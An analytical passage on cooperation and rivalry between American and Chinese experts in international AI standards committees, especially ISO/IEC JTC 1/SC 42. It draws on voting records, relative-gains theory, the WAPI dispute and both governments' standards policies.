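This list suggests that the Americans were not mainly trying to hold China back. Three of the five proposals had Indian editors and one had a Korean editor. The United States also had no objection to the joint project with China. The United Kingdom objected to six resolutions at Versailles alone, including requests to give existing projects more time.

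The resolutions don't give reasons for the objections. The United States and the United Kingdom may have thought the committee had taken on too much. SC 42 named balancing new projects with finishing old ones as a challenge in 2024, and it set up a group to improve the quality of proposals. The United States opposed five of the ten requests for ballots on new projects considered across the two plenaries. This looks more like general reluctance to start projects than a policy towards one country, though ten proposals are too few to be sure.

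Boyd, an American, convened the working group on data, which recommended the Chinese-edited proposal for a framework for describing machine-learning models. The American and British delegations then opposed it at the plenary, and seven countries abstained: Australia, Austria, Brazil, France, South Korea, Luxembourg and Sweden. The 2025 business plan nevertheless includes "model description" among SC 42's new areas of work, so American opposition at the plenary was not enough to keep the subject off the programme. The working group's recommendation suggests that its experts were more favourable to the proposal than the American delegation was. It doesn't prove that Boyd himself favoured the proposal, because a convenor has to pass on what the group has agreed.

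Something similar happened with the Indian proposal on reliability. Minutes of the Bureau of Indian Standards describe a working-group meeting on 16 May 2024 at which British and Chinese experts suggested changing the title from "Reliability of AI systems" to "Reliability Assessment of AI Systems", and everyone agreed. Five months later the British delegation objected to starting the ballot on the proposal, while the Chinese delegation didn't. The disagreement on this project was as much between experts and delegations as between East and West, as one would expect if people speak for themselves in the working groups and for their countries in the plenary.

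American opposition may also soften when a text changes. The Seoul vote on lightweight AI (systems that can run with little computing power) was on whether to hold a second ballot. At Versailles, SC 42 narrowed the project's scope, excluding methods for making model training more efficient. Canada and Germany abstained, but the United States no longer objected. The narrower scope may have satisfied the Americans, or they may have given up on a project that had already won approval.

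China did not object to or abstain from any of the 68 resolutions. This does not necessarily mean it agreed with all of them, because a national body can raise concerns in a working group before the plenary or vote against a project later in a ballot by correspondence. China also needs other members' votes and experts for its own proposals, so it has good reason not to oppose theirs in public. Still, if Chinese delegates had come to obstruct the committee's work, the records of the two meetings would probably show some sign of it.

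More recently, Philippe Metzger, secretary-general of the IEC, described the world as more fragmented and said "it's much more difficult to reach consensus" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Metzger is well placed to judge, but he was speaking about the world in general, not SC 42, and he gave no figures. The 2024 resolutions can't confirm a trend either. Only one resolution in Seoul drew an objection, compared with nine in Versailles, but Versailles had more new projects to consider, and most of the disagreements there did not involve the Chinese.

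### Members, meetings and publications

In a 2019 presentation, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 listed 22 participating members, including the United States, China and Russia, and 14 observers. By September 2025 it had 49 participating members and 26 observers. More than 800 experts were taking part in its work, and about 250 people attended each plenary, half of them online. China's 106 registered experts were at most about one in eight of the experts taking part.

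By then the committee had published 40 documents, eight of them in the previous year, and was working on 61 more. The eight included a standard for auditors of AI management systems, guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on people, and specifications on bias and on explaining a model's outputs. Two were technical reports, on environmental sustainability and on the benefits of AI. Technical reports contain no requirements, so rivals can approve them without giving anything up, and counting publications doesn't distinguish these easy agreements from difficult ones.

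Attendance has also held up. After Versailles, SC 42 met in Delhi and then in Sydney. The benchmarking consortium MLCommons attended the Sydney plenary and reported that two standards on testing AI had just reached the publication stage. American and Chinese experts again attended when the committee met in Singapore in April 2026.

SC 42's parent committee, JTC 1, had met in Chengdu the previous November. According to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*, more than 100 delegates came from the United States, China, Russia and elsewhere, and Fan Kefeng led a Chinese delegation of 29. SESEC credits China with promoting a new group on neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modelled on the brain, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 confirms that the meeting set the group up. The group was temporary and was only meant to study an existing report and make recommendations. Even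 so, a committee with American members let China start a group on computer hardware, over which the two governments are bitterly at odds.

This is good evidence that the experts meet and produce documents together, but it doesn't show that they trust one another. Two engineers may check every line of each other's drafts because they distrust each other, and the resulting standard may be better for it. Publication also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Opponents of a clause may have stopped objecting because they came to see its merits, because they were tired, or because their employers had already decided to ignore the standard.

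We could learn more from successive drafts and the comments on each. They would help us distinguish persuasion, such as an American expert dropping an objection after a Chinese colleague ran a new test, from avoidance, such as both sides removing the disputed clause. But opening SC 42's working documents on ISO's website requires a user account. The Indian minutes show how much such papers might reveal, as they name the countries whose experts suggested a change and report the result.

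### Competition for leadership posts

Experts on a committee may cooperate on a text while their countries compete to run the committee. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) found that a common worry in Washington, that China is taking over international standards bodies, is exaggerated. They wrote their paper, *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

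China took part in 465 of ISO's technical committees and subcommittees in 2005 and in 668 in 2021, which put it third, after the United Kingdom and Germany. It had less success in leading them. In 2021 it held 69 ISO secretariats, slightly fewer than in 2016, and ranked sixth behind Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Japan. These figures cover all of ISO's fields, and the latest are now five years old. They don't show who leads the committees that matter most, but SC 42's list of officers gives no sign of a Chinese takeover there.

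More recently, Chinese officials have claimed that China leads the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), but 49 of those cover applications in particular sectors.

Sheehan and Feldgoise also looked at how Chinese experts behave in standards committees of all kinds. In 2021 NIST asked for comments on China's part in international standards. Of 15 submissions from private organisations in the United States, mostly industry associations, one described a case of undue Chinese influence and two others said there was a problem. American standards professionals told Sheehan and Feldgoise privately that Chinese participants usually follow the rules. Some submit good, well-resourced proposals, and others submit weak ones that the committee quickly rejects.

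There are exceptions. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Chinese participants at two telecoms meetings had been told to vote for Huawei's proposal. Sheehan and Feldgoise think this kind of bloc voting occurs mainly where governments are the members, as in ITU. They call their overall conclusion tentative, because American companies may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China or an excessive response from Washington. I would add that the submissions came from industry associations, whose members often sell to China.

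American and European standards experts also oppose shutting out their Chinese colleagues. According to Sheehan and Feldgoise, they agree that trying to exclude China would probably destroy the international standards system. Their reasons may be commercial rather than personal, since a company that wants to sell the same product everywhere needs Chinese engineers to accept the standard too.

Chinese leadership is much more visible in ITU. At ITU's July 2026 summit in Geneva, Stokel-Walker found Chinese companies and institutions prominent throughout the standards programme. A state-backed Chinese academy was leading work to turn an ITU standard for testing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, into a working test system. A new ITU group on embodied AI, which covers robots and other physical machines, had Chinese leaders and planned to meet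 next in Hangzhou. Arnaud Taddei of the American company Broadcom, who chairs ITU's study group on security, complained that Western executives no longer knew what ITU was, while the Chinese had planned and organised themselves.

His complaint suggests that Chinese leadership in ITU is partly due to Western absence. Sheehan and Feldgoise had already reported that some American companies left ITU's standards work because of the many poor proposals there. Good attendance at SC 42 may therefore give too favourable a picture of AI standards as a whole, since the two countries' experts can also put their effort into different organisations.

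### Settled subjects and the frontier

Experts may find it easy to cooperate because they leave the hardest subjects alone. The study by Roberts and Ziosi is relevant, although it isn't about China and the United States. They held 50 semi-structured interviews, with prepared questions and room to follow up on the answers. They deliberately chose people with different interests: standards writers in the established bodies, people from competing organisations, and people from the governments and companies that use standards. People who write standards tend to favour having more of them. One interviewee said, "Everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO."

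The interviews focused on fairness in large language models, which generate text. Engineers have studied unfairness in simpler systems for years. If a program sorts job applications into "interview" and "reject", they can compare how often it selects men and women. A language model may write a reference, a story or medical advice, so there is often no single rate to compare. Companies also update the model frequently.

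Even where there is a rate, countries may disagree about what it should be. Under the four-fifths rule used in the United States, if an employer selects 50% of male applicants, a rate below 40% for women may indicate discrimination. One interviewee said that deploying a system that followed a standard based on this rule would be illegal in the United Kingdom. The American and British governments are close allies, so friendly relations would not resolve the disagreement. One ISO/IEC report on bias largely avoids the problem by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy, without directly addressing fairness.

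Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees thought that the established bodies had good reputations, robust procedures and broad membership. They also said that few organisations adopt the standards, some groups can't afford to take part, the committees are not used to questions of value, and AI changes faster than the committees can write standards. A standard takes between 18 months and three years to develop. One participant estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, and others complained that new members reopened questions the group had nearly settled.

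SC 42's timetables support the complaint that its work is slow. At its two plenaries in 2024, it revised the schedules of nine projects, mostly to 36 months. A document on checking whether AI systems meet their requirements was due for publication in July 2025 after the first meeting and in July 2026 after the second. But none of the resolutions changing these schedules cited a dispute between Americans and Chinese.

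Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the established bodies should standardise "trailing-edge" matters, on which people already know what good practice looks like, and leave the "leading edge" to faster organisations. They prefer a partnership in which ISO and IEC set out the general process and faster bodies supply the detailed tests. They also considered two alternatives. Newer organisations could replace the old ones, as happened with the internet, but internet companies needed common standards for their products to work together, whereas AI companies have less need of common safety standards and so may not write strict ones without outside pressure. The established bodies could also speed up, but then they might lose the careful procedures that make people trust them.

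The study covered one subject and is not presented as representative of all advanced AI. But it raises a doubt about the cooperation in SC 42. If the committee mostly takes up questions once engineers have a fair idea of the answer, rivals can agree there without settling anything that divides them. Several interviewees also described leading AI companies, such as OpenAI, as largely absent from the standards process. If so, American and Chinese experts may be cooperating without many of the people who build the most advanced American systems.

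SC 42 has begun to move closer to the frontier, partly in the way Roberts and Ziosi recommend. It made MLCommons a formal liaison in October 2024. The two testing standards published around the time of the Sydney plenary both cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples of standardised tests. MLCommons is also contributing to ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Singapore proposed. It covers how to build good benchmarks for generative AI and how to conduct red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do something harmful.

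That standard could be a harder test of cooperation than terminology or data quality. The experts will have to decide what a safety test should look for, and an answer that one government considers harmful may be ordinary political speech to another. They could avoid the problem by standardising only the procedure and letting each country choose the content. More advanced systems are further off. In its 2025 plan, the working group that Ning Sun convenes put a "potential AGI related topic" at least five years away. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

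## Unequal gains: why rivals may refuse a standard that helps both

Two countries may agree that a common standard would help both of them and still fight over which one to adopt. Functionalists have little to say about such fights, because they expect the task itself to determine what should be done. Realists, who explain international relations by the power and insecurity of states, expect them and think power often decides whose standard wins. Some realists add that a state may turn down a standard it would benefit from if its rival would benefit more.

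### Power and the choice of a standard

Stephen Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) examined how states had dealt with broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and satellite observation of other countries. Many scholars at the time explained international cooperation as a way to correct market failure. They argued that states miss deals that would help everyone because they lack information or can't check that others are keeping their word, and that a well-designed institution can solve these problems.

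Krasner thought the problem in communications was usually that states wanted different arrangements, several of which were efficient, meaning that no state could do better without another doing worse. Economists call the set of such arrangements the Pareto frontier. Clever design can get states to the frontier, but it doesn't determine which point on it they should choose.

Krasner found little conflict where states mainly wanted to avoid an outcome that was bad for all of them, as in the allocation of radio frequencies before the 1970s. New technologies later changed states' interests and power, and states began to fight over who got what. Bargaining power mostly settled those disputes. States still needed common rules, since all of them would have been worse off without any. But where states disagreed about basic principles and power was very unequal, as in cross-border radio broadcasting,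 no common rules emerged and the stronger states did as they pleased.

According to Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, the sociologists Loya and Boli see standard-setting at ISO and IEC as a search for the objectively best answer, which experts who share scientific methods can find without much interference from states or companies. Mitrany would have welcomed this argument, but electrical plugs are a counterexample. A common plug would help trade, and in some countries it would be safer than the present one, but switching would take hundreds of millions of adapters and eventually new sockets in every building. Engineers can determine which plug is safest, but their expertise doesn't settle which countries should pay to replace theirs.

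*The Politics of International Standardization*, a recent dissertation that uses a new database on ISO, also finds that political, economic and strategic factors drive standardization there.

### Why some countries win more often

American manufacturers have often felt that they do badly in ISO and IEC, although the United States should do well there if power settles these contests. Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, start from a game called the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. If one has already bought the tickets, the other does better to go along than to stay at home. Shaping the early draft of a standard gives the same advantage as buying the tickets first.

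Mattli and Büthe think that national institutions largely determine who moves first in setting an international standard. In the United States, several hundred organisations write product standards. They compete with one another, get part of their income from selling standards, and tend to share news of international projects only with their own members. Most European countries have a single national body, organised much like ISO, which passes news to companies and settles on one national position. European companies therefore hear about projects earlier and present a more unified position, although nobody designed their national systems for this purpose.

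In 2001 and 2002 the two researchers surveyed companies in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom and received 1,385 usable responses. Large majorities of both American and European companies expected more standards to be developed internationally. But only 52% of the American companies thought that standards should be developed "first and foremost" internationally, compared with 93% of the European ones. American companies also reported more often that new ISO and IEC proposals differed from what they already did. A company's size made no significant difference to how often it got involved, after controlling for other factors.

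Büthe and Mattli argue that power can't explain this gap, because the United States and Europe are about equally strong economically. One could reply that Europe has many votes in ISO and the United States has one. Their work on accounting rules, which they summarise in The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), is more convincing because it shows the same country, with the same economic power, getting a different result. American interests lose in ISO but tend to prevail in international accounting standards, where American institutions pass on information and present a unified position.

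The survey covered chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products and steel. It didn't cover software or China, and it is now about 25 years old. By its logic, China should still do well in SC 42, because one state body directs Chinese standardisation and one large committee prepares its positions. The Americans are at less of a disadvantage there than in steel, because they too have a single mirror committee. So far, any advantage China has hasn't brought it many posts.

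### When a rival's gain counts against a deal

Suppose the United States and China each propose a standard for the same thing, and no common standard is worth nothing to either country. The numbers in the table below are invented, and larger is better. The last column uses a formula explained after the table.

| Outcome | Gain to the United States | Gain to China | The less favoured side accepts if |
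|---|---|---|---|
| No common standard | 0 | 0 | – |
| American proposal | 4 | 3 | k is below 3 |
| Chinese proposal | 3 | 4 | k is below 3 |
| More one-sided American proposal | 5 | 1 | k is below 0.25 |

If each country cares only about its own gain, both will accept any of these proposals rather than have no standard. They will argue over which to adopt, as Krasner would expect, but neither will abandon the negotiations permanently.

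In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Joseph Grieco (1988) argued that states care about their partners' gains as well as their own. With no world government to protect them, they worry that a partner may become an enemy and turn its larger share of the profits into weapons or influence. Grieco drew on Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist of the time, who wrote that insecure states have to ask "Who will gain more?" Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they all fear falling behind, though not all of them want to get ahead.

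He put this into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

The value of an agreement to a state is U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k measures how much the state cares about the gap between them. Under the American proposal, China gains 3 and the United States gains 4, so for China U = 3 − k(4 − 3) = 3 − k. The agreement is worth having for China as long as k is below 3, so China could care twice as much about the gap as about its own gain (k = 2) and still accept.

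Under the one-sided proposal, U = 1 − k(5 − 1), or 1 − 4k, which is positive only if k is below 0.25. China gains from this standard in absolute terms, but it would refuse if it cared even a third as much about the gap as about its own gain.

The same concern makes the choice between the two fairly even proposals more contentious. China's own proposal is worth 4 + k to China and the American one is worth 3 − k, a difference of 1 + 2k. That difference is one point when k is zero and five points when k is 2. Bargaining in a committee could therefore become much harder long before either country refused to have a common standard at all.

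Bargaining can also even out the gains. Grieco mentions the subsidies that helped draw Italy and Ireland into the European Monetary System, and Sweden's offer to provide most of the money for a Nordic development bank that would largely support Norwegian industry. In a standards committee, the favoured side might offer cheap patent licences or agree to include the other side's method as an option. If such a concession changed the one-sided split from 5 and 1 to 4 and 2, China would accept the standard at any k below 1, four times the previous limit.

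Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found several faults in Grieco's formula. Grieco's written argument suggests that a state will refuse whenever its partner gains more, but his formula often permits agreement in such cases. In Lieshout's example, a state expects 25 units and its partner expects 60. With k at 0.7, the result is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive, so the state accepts a deal that gives its partner more than twice as much.

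His more important objection is that Grieco neglects the status quo. A state compares an agreement with what would happen without it, and the gains without it are rarely zero for both sides. Suppose American companies already dominate a market, and without a common standard the United States would gain 6 and China nothing. China would accept the fairly even American proposal however much it cared about the gap, because the agreement narrows the gap from 6 points to 1. The United States would refuse, since it would gain less and lose most of its lead. In this example, the leading country has the stronger reason to block a common standard.

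The formula shows what follows from a given level of rivalry, but it doesn't predict much until somebody measures k. Grieco believed that k is above zero even between allies and varies with circumstances. If a government refuses a standard, anyone can say afterwards that its k must have been high. To test the formula fairly, researchers would need separate evidence of how much the government fears its rival, such as its military planning, and would then check whether it refuses standards that would plainly benefit its own companies.

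### WAPI and Wi-Fi

China and the United States have already fought over a standard for wireless network security, partly in JTC 1, the committee that later created SC 42. Wi-Fi came from IEEE, and anyone could read its specifications for free. China developed its own security method, WAPI, and said that Wi-Fi wasn't secure enough.

In May 2003 China issued two standards that would have made WAPI compulsory from December, according to an American industry timeline by Rollins. American companies first raised objections with the Chinese at a technical level, and in the autumn they met SAC and the group that had developed WAPI. China postponed the rule until June 2004 but didn't withdraw it. In December 2003 it named the Chinese companies that foreign manufacturers would have to work with.

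The licensing terms caused most of the alarm. Cromer explains in *China's WAPI Policy* that WAPI was proprietary, and that a foreign company could get access to it only through one of about two dozen Chinese firms, some of them potential competitors. These firms could have charged high prices or demanded foreign technology in return. Cromer found it unclear whether WAPI was any more secure than Wi-Fi, and argued that the policy broke the World Trade Organization's rules on departing from international standards.

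In March 2004 Intel announced that it would stop shipping Wi-Fi chips to China. The American secretaries of state and commerce and the trade representative wrote jointly to the Chinese government. According to the American trade representative's office (USTR, 2004), China agreed the following month to suspend the rule indefinitely, revise WAPI based on comments from Chinese and foreign companies, and take part in international work on wireless encryption.

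China then took WAPI to the international bodies, where it competed with 802.11i, the IEEE's improved Wi-Fi security standard, in a ballot from October 2005 to March 2006. InformationWeek reported 22% support for WAPI and 86% for 802.11i. The Chinese network CERNET put the count at eight votes to 24. National bodies that explained their votes complained that WAPI's development had been fairly closed, that its owners had not disclosed some of its algorithms, and that it didn't work with existing Wi-Fi equipment. Some also complained about intense lobbying. The Chinese group behind WAPI accused its opponents of "dirty tricks", the Mail & Guardian reported, and China said it would keep using the standard at home.

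Wi-Fi became the ordinary standard in China too. Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin report in *Strategic technology competition revisited* that WAPI remains compulsory in government departments and other sensitive institutions. They also note that many scholars date China's more assertive standards policy from this dispute.

The case is evidence against functionalism. Engineers and companies tried for months to settle a technical problem, but China dropped the compulsory rule only after three members of the American cabinet intervened. Krasner's account fits better. Both countries wanted wireless networks to work but disagreed about whose method to use, and each used the power it had. China relied on the size of its market, and the United States relied on its chips and trade diplomacy.

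Power explains the ballot less well. Each national body had one vote, Wi-Fi was already in laptops around the world, and the members had ordinary engineering reasons for rejecting a method they couldn't fully inspect. It is unclear how much the lobbying added to those reasons.

Grieco's argument gets little support. The American companies complained mainly about their own losses, such as paying competitors and giving away technology, and a company has reason to refuse a loss even if it doesn't care about relative gains. The Chinese side later accepted a rival's standard for most uses, although American chipmakers stood to profit from it. It held out only in government offices, where Beijing feared foreign surveillance.

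### Which AI standards should cause the most conflict

Krasner and Grieco wrote long before SC 42 existed, and neither ranked AI standards. The order below, from least to most expected conflict, is inferred from their arguments. The last column shows whether anything in the record supports it.

| Type of standard | How the gains could be unequal | Support from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Hardly at all, since switching means rewriting documents | China has adopted SC 42's terminology standard |
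| Test methods | A method may favour one country's products | No country objected in 2024 to a project on performance measures with an American and a Chinese editor |
| Management systems | Companies that already keep such records pay less to comply | China has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Agent protocols | Companies that already use the chosen protocol avoid rebuilding their systems | None |
| Patented interfaces | One side collects royalties or controls licences | WAPI, by analogy |
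| Surveillance uses | One government may want no common standard at all | Indirect: governments cooperate less on ethical standards |

Agreeing on vocabulary comes close to Krasner's pure coordination. American and Chinese engineers may prefer different definitions of "bias", but the choice between them has little effect on either country's wealth or security.

Test methods and management systems impose some costs, usually on companies in both countries. The two could easily swap places in the ranking. A method for counting errors ranks close to vocabulary, but a benchmark that puts one country's models at the top of a list buyers consult does not. A management standard leaves companies free to build what they like, though it brings work to auditors who already know it.

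An agent protocol is a set of rules that AI agents from different makers use to identify themselves, exchange requests and pass on results. A protocol becomes more valuable as more people use it, so an early lead can be hard to reverse. If the two countries' companies have each built on a different protocol, the choice resembles the one between the American and Chinese proposals in the worked example. If only one side has built anything, the split of gains is more like 5 and 1. Free licences would reduce the inequality but not remove it, because the losing companies would still have to rebuild their products.

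Patents make the inequality visible and lasting. The patent holder can collect royalties on every sale of a product that uses the interface, and a government may worry that the holder will refuse a licence during a crisis. With a free protocol, the losing side's main expense is the one-time cost of switching.

Surveillance comes last for a different reason. Grieco's formula applies when both sides gain something from a common standard but may object to how the gains are divided. Two governments that disagree over whether the police should identify people in a crowd may not both gain. Their dispute is closer to Krasner's cases of broadcasting and satellite observation, in which states disagreed about principles. The ranking applies only to the use of the technology, since engineers, who play a different "game" in von Ingersleben-Seip's sense, could still agree on how to measure its errors.

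### Does it help that many countries take part?

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) accepted that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but argued that it matters much less when more states are involved. He also found that it matters less when the underlying problem isn't a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Choosing a standard usually isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that secretly departs from a common interface mostly harms itself.

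The one-sided standard from the worked example shows how including more countries can make China more willing to accept. If k is 0.5 and China compares itself only with the United States, the standard is worth 1 − 0.5 × 4, or −1, to China, and it refuses. Suppose instead that ten countries take part, and that the United States gains 5 while the rest, including China, gain 1 each. If China compares itself with the average of the other nine countries, the gap shrinks from 4 to about 0.44. The standard is then worth about 0.78 to China, and it accepts.

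This result depends on China caring equally about all nine. If nine-tenths of its concern is about the United States, the gap that matters is 3.6, the standard is worth −0.8 to China, and China refuses again. SC 42's large membership therefore helps little if Washington and Beijing each care mainly about how their gains compare with the other's. Snidal himself acknowledged that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are much more important than the rest.

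Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal answered in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993) with a further proof that his main result doesn't depend on those assumptions. But the proof concerns the number of states, so it doesn't solve the problem of two rivals who matter far more to each other than any other state does.

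The voting rules also support Snidal's side. Neither China nor the United States can block an SC 42 standard alone, so refusing a standard may not prevent it. Suppose the other members adopt the one-sided standard without China, and the United States still gains 3 from it. China then gains nothing and faces a gap of 3, an outcome worth −3k. Joining is worth 1 − 4k, so China does better to join if k is below 1, rather than only if k is below 0.25. If the United States would gain 4 or more without China, China does better to join at any value of k.

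This argument is weaker for a standard that is useful only if both countries adopt it, such as a protocol for agents that trade between American and Chinese companies. If the United States gains nothing without China, the limit falls back to 0.25. The argument is also weaker if China can find other partners. Mattli and Büthe note that realists may expect powerful states to set up rival institutions when the existing ones don't suit them. Zhu and colleagues report that China is promoting standards built around open-source AI and directing more of its multilateral standards work towards developing countries, partly because of restrictions on its companies in Western markets. If enough users elsewhere adopted a Chinese standard, it would have value without American agreement, and China would have less reason to accept one with unequal gains.

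Most of the American objections in SC 42 in 2024 were to projects from countries other than China, which is a small sign that relative gains were not the reason for them. But all of those projects were low or in the middle of the ranking. A harder test of the theory would be if SC 42 had to choose between an American and a Chinese agent protocol, each already used by companies.

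## How governments direct and restrict the committees' work

In 2024 and 2025, American and Chinese experts kept drafting standards in SC 42 while their governments fought over chips and tariffs. That doesn't prove the committee's work is insulated from politics, because governments can also influence it through funding, instructions to officials, export law, procurement and the choice of which standards organisation to use.

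Even the cautious version of Mitrany's theory fails if governments dictate technical answers or choose the experts' foreign contacts. For several years, American export law came close to determining which Chinese engineers Americans could talk to.

### Why standards work needed an exemption from export controls

American export controls cover information as well as goods. If an American engineer explains an unpublished technique to a foreign colleague, the explanation can legally count as an export. She usually needs no licence for ordinary technology, but she may need one even for very basic technical information if her colleague works for an organisation on the Entity List. This is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations it considers a risk to American security or foreign policy.

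Engineers on a standards committee routinely disclose information about their companies' methods. To argue for one way of measuring a model's errors, they may have to explain how their own company measures them, long before the committee publishes anything.

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, and IEEE, the Wi-Fi Alliance and two other industry bodies briefly restricted the company's activities. The department issued a temporary licence that same month for some work with Huawei on 5G standards, according to *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* (2024). Zhu and colleagues report that working with Huawei on standards remained legally risky for Western firms for a few years.

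Companies found the risk hard to manage. A speaker quoted in WTTL's *Standards Export Control Rule Published* says that some listed companies take part in standards work, and that others at a meeting sometimes "don't even know who will be at the table until they get there". A cautious American company might therefore send nobody, or tell its representative to say little. Huawei's engineers had no such worry, so a measure meant to weaken Huawei could have left it with more influence over the standard.

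The Commerce Department revised its rules in 2020, 2022 and 2024 to deal with this. The last revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024), states that export controls should "not impede the participation and leadership of U.S. companies" in legitimate standards work. The rule removed certain technology and software from the controls when released for a "standards-related activity", a term the bureau also defined more broadly than before. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS amends EAR to expand standards related activity exemptions* (2024), this applies to releases to every organisation on the Entity List. The main condition, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department, BIS Issues New Rule To Help Safeguard U.S. Role* (2024), is that the standard must be published or the participants must intend to publish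 it.

Under this rule, an American engineer can explain a draft test for classification errors to a Huawei engineer in SC 42, because ISO will publish the result. She might need a licence to give the same explanation if her company and Huawei met privately to plan a joint product. The exemption covers only fairly low-level technology, so she also can't share the design of an advanced AI chip by calling it a contribution to a standard.

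The exemption matters for AI as well as telephones. In October 2019 the Commerce Department added SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and Hikvision to the Entity List. Zhu and colleagues note that all four helped draft China's first national standard on face recognition. Without an exemption, an American expert would take a legal risk by discussing face recognition tests with engineers from some of the Chinese companies that know most about the technology.

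A functionalist could count this as a success, because the US government changed its law to protect technical work from its rivalry with China. But the Commerce Department acted to help American companies compete, partly on their advice. The exemption lets SC 42's experts talk freely, and the department could narrow it again if it decided that Chinese companies were gaining more.

### American strategy since 2023

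In May 2023 the Biden administration published a *National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology*. Zhu and colleagues call it the first of its kind and think it marked a shift towards treating standards as a security matter, though it left the drafting to experts. The administration wanted to invest more in standards, get more Americans to take part, train people for the work, and protect the integrity of the process from rivals.

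NIST already had a publicly funded budget of $1.24 billion in 2023, according to Rühlig's testimony to a US congressional commission, *Transatlantic tech de-risking from China* (2023), which also notes that Europe has no equivalent body. Rühlig considers the American system more state-led than the European one in this respect. However, the budget includes NIST's scientific research, so it doesn't show how much the government spends on committees.

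Zhu and colleagues cite a think tank under China's industry ministry, which concluded that Washington's new strategy adopted a "high-intensity government intervention model". They also cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who thinks that each country may be wrong to see the other's technology policy as a single national effort. Even if that view is wrong, officials in either country who believe that the other's engineers are under orders have a reason to organise their own.

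The Trump administration has been more openly competitive. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One of the centre's tasks became ensuring American dominance of international AI standards. In February 2026 it began an initiative meant to let industry lead the drafting of standards for AI agents and to secure American leadership in international bodies.

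The White House set out its wider policy in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025), officials were instructed to use the country's position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to support approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The Atlantic Council lists the OECD, the G7 and the G20 among the bodies where the administration wants to counter its adversaries. The plan also names ITU, but not ISO or IEC. The White House's specific complaint about standards is that Chinese companies have tried to shape those for face recognition and surveillance, areas where realists would expect the most conflict.

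These instructions apply to federal officials, not to the engineers from Google and Microsoft on the American mirror committee. The available SC 42 resolutions date from 2024, before the plan, so they can't show whether American votes have changed since.

In one case the White House did dictate the content of a technical document. PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans* reports that the US plan ordered NIST to remove certain references from its work. These were references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion in the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST has a seat on the American mirror committee, and an employee who raised these subjects in SC 42 would now be contradicting her agency's instructions. The order conflicts with even Mitrany's cautious version of insulation,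 although the framework is an American document and the order didn't concern China.

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations. ISO, IEC and ITU weren't among them. He couldn't have withdrawn the country from ISO in the same way, because the American member is ANSI, a private body. The government could still withdraw its own experts and money, but American companies would keep their seats. The government could withdraw the United States from ITU directly, since ITU's members are states.

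### What Beijing asks of its experts

Zhu and colleagues examined what the Chinese government wants from AI standards. They searched a legal database linked to Peking University for policies on AI standardisation, found five, and followed the references in these until they had 38 documents, dating from 1997 to July 2024. They then recorded the aims and methods in each. The most common aim, in 19 documents, was to take Chinese standards abroad, followed by giving companies and markets a larger role, in 18. The most common method, in 11, was to use the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme for building infrastructure in other countries.

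They attribute China's turn to companies, open source and developing countries partly to Western restrictions on its firms. But among the 38 documents, these themes are less common in those from after 2018, when the trade war with the United States began. If the restrictions had caused the change, one would expect them to be more common.

| What the document calls for | 19 documents up to January 2018 | 19 later documents |
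|---|---|---|
| Taking Chinese standards abroad | 11 | 8 |
| A larger role for companies and markets | 10 | 8 |
| Using the Belt and Road Initiative | 9 | 2 |

All three ideas were common before the trade war, so American restrictions can't have been their original cause. The lower numbers afterwards don't prove that Beijing lost interest, because many of the later documents are laws on narrower subjects, such as personal data. Open source isn't one of the ten categories in the analysis, so the evidence for that part of the argument comes from other sources, including the success of free Chinese models such as DeepSeek's and China's action plan of July 2025, in which the government promises open-source platforms and help for developing countries.

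The Chinese state remains involved even as companies take a larger role. In a separate briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Zhu calls the Chinese system "enterprise-led and state-guided". This fits Kerry's account, in which state agencies organise companies to do the drafting. Foreign companies can sometimes contribute too, as Microsoft and IBM did to a Chinese white paper on AI standards in 2021.

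The state's guidance can extend to the text of a standard. A Chinese national standard on generative AI lists the main risks in training data and output, and the first is violating "core socialist values". The drafters took the list directly from rules issued by seven government departments. Political authorities decided this question for the technical committee, much as the White House did for NIST. Zhu and colleagues say China may lack the will or the ability to turn this standard into an international one.

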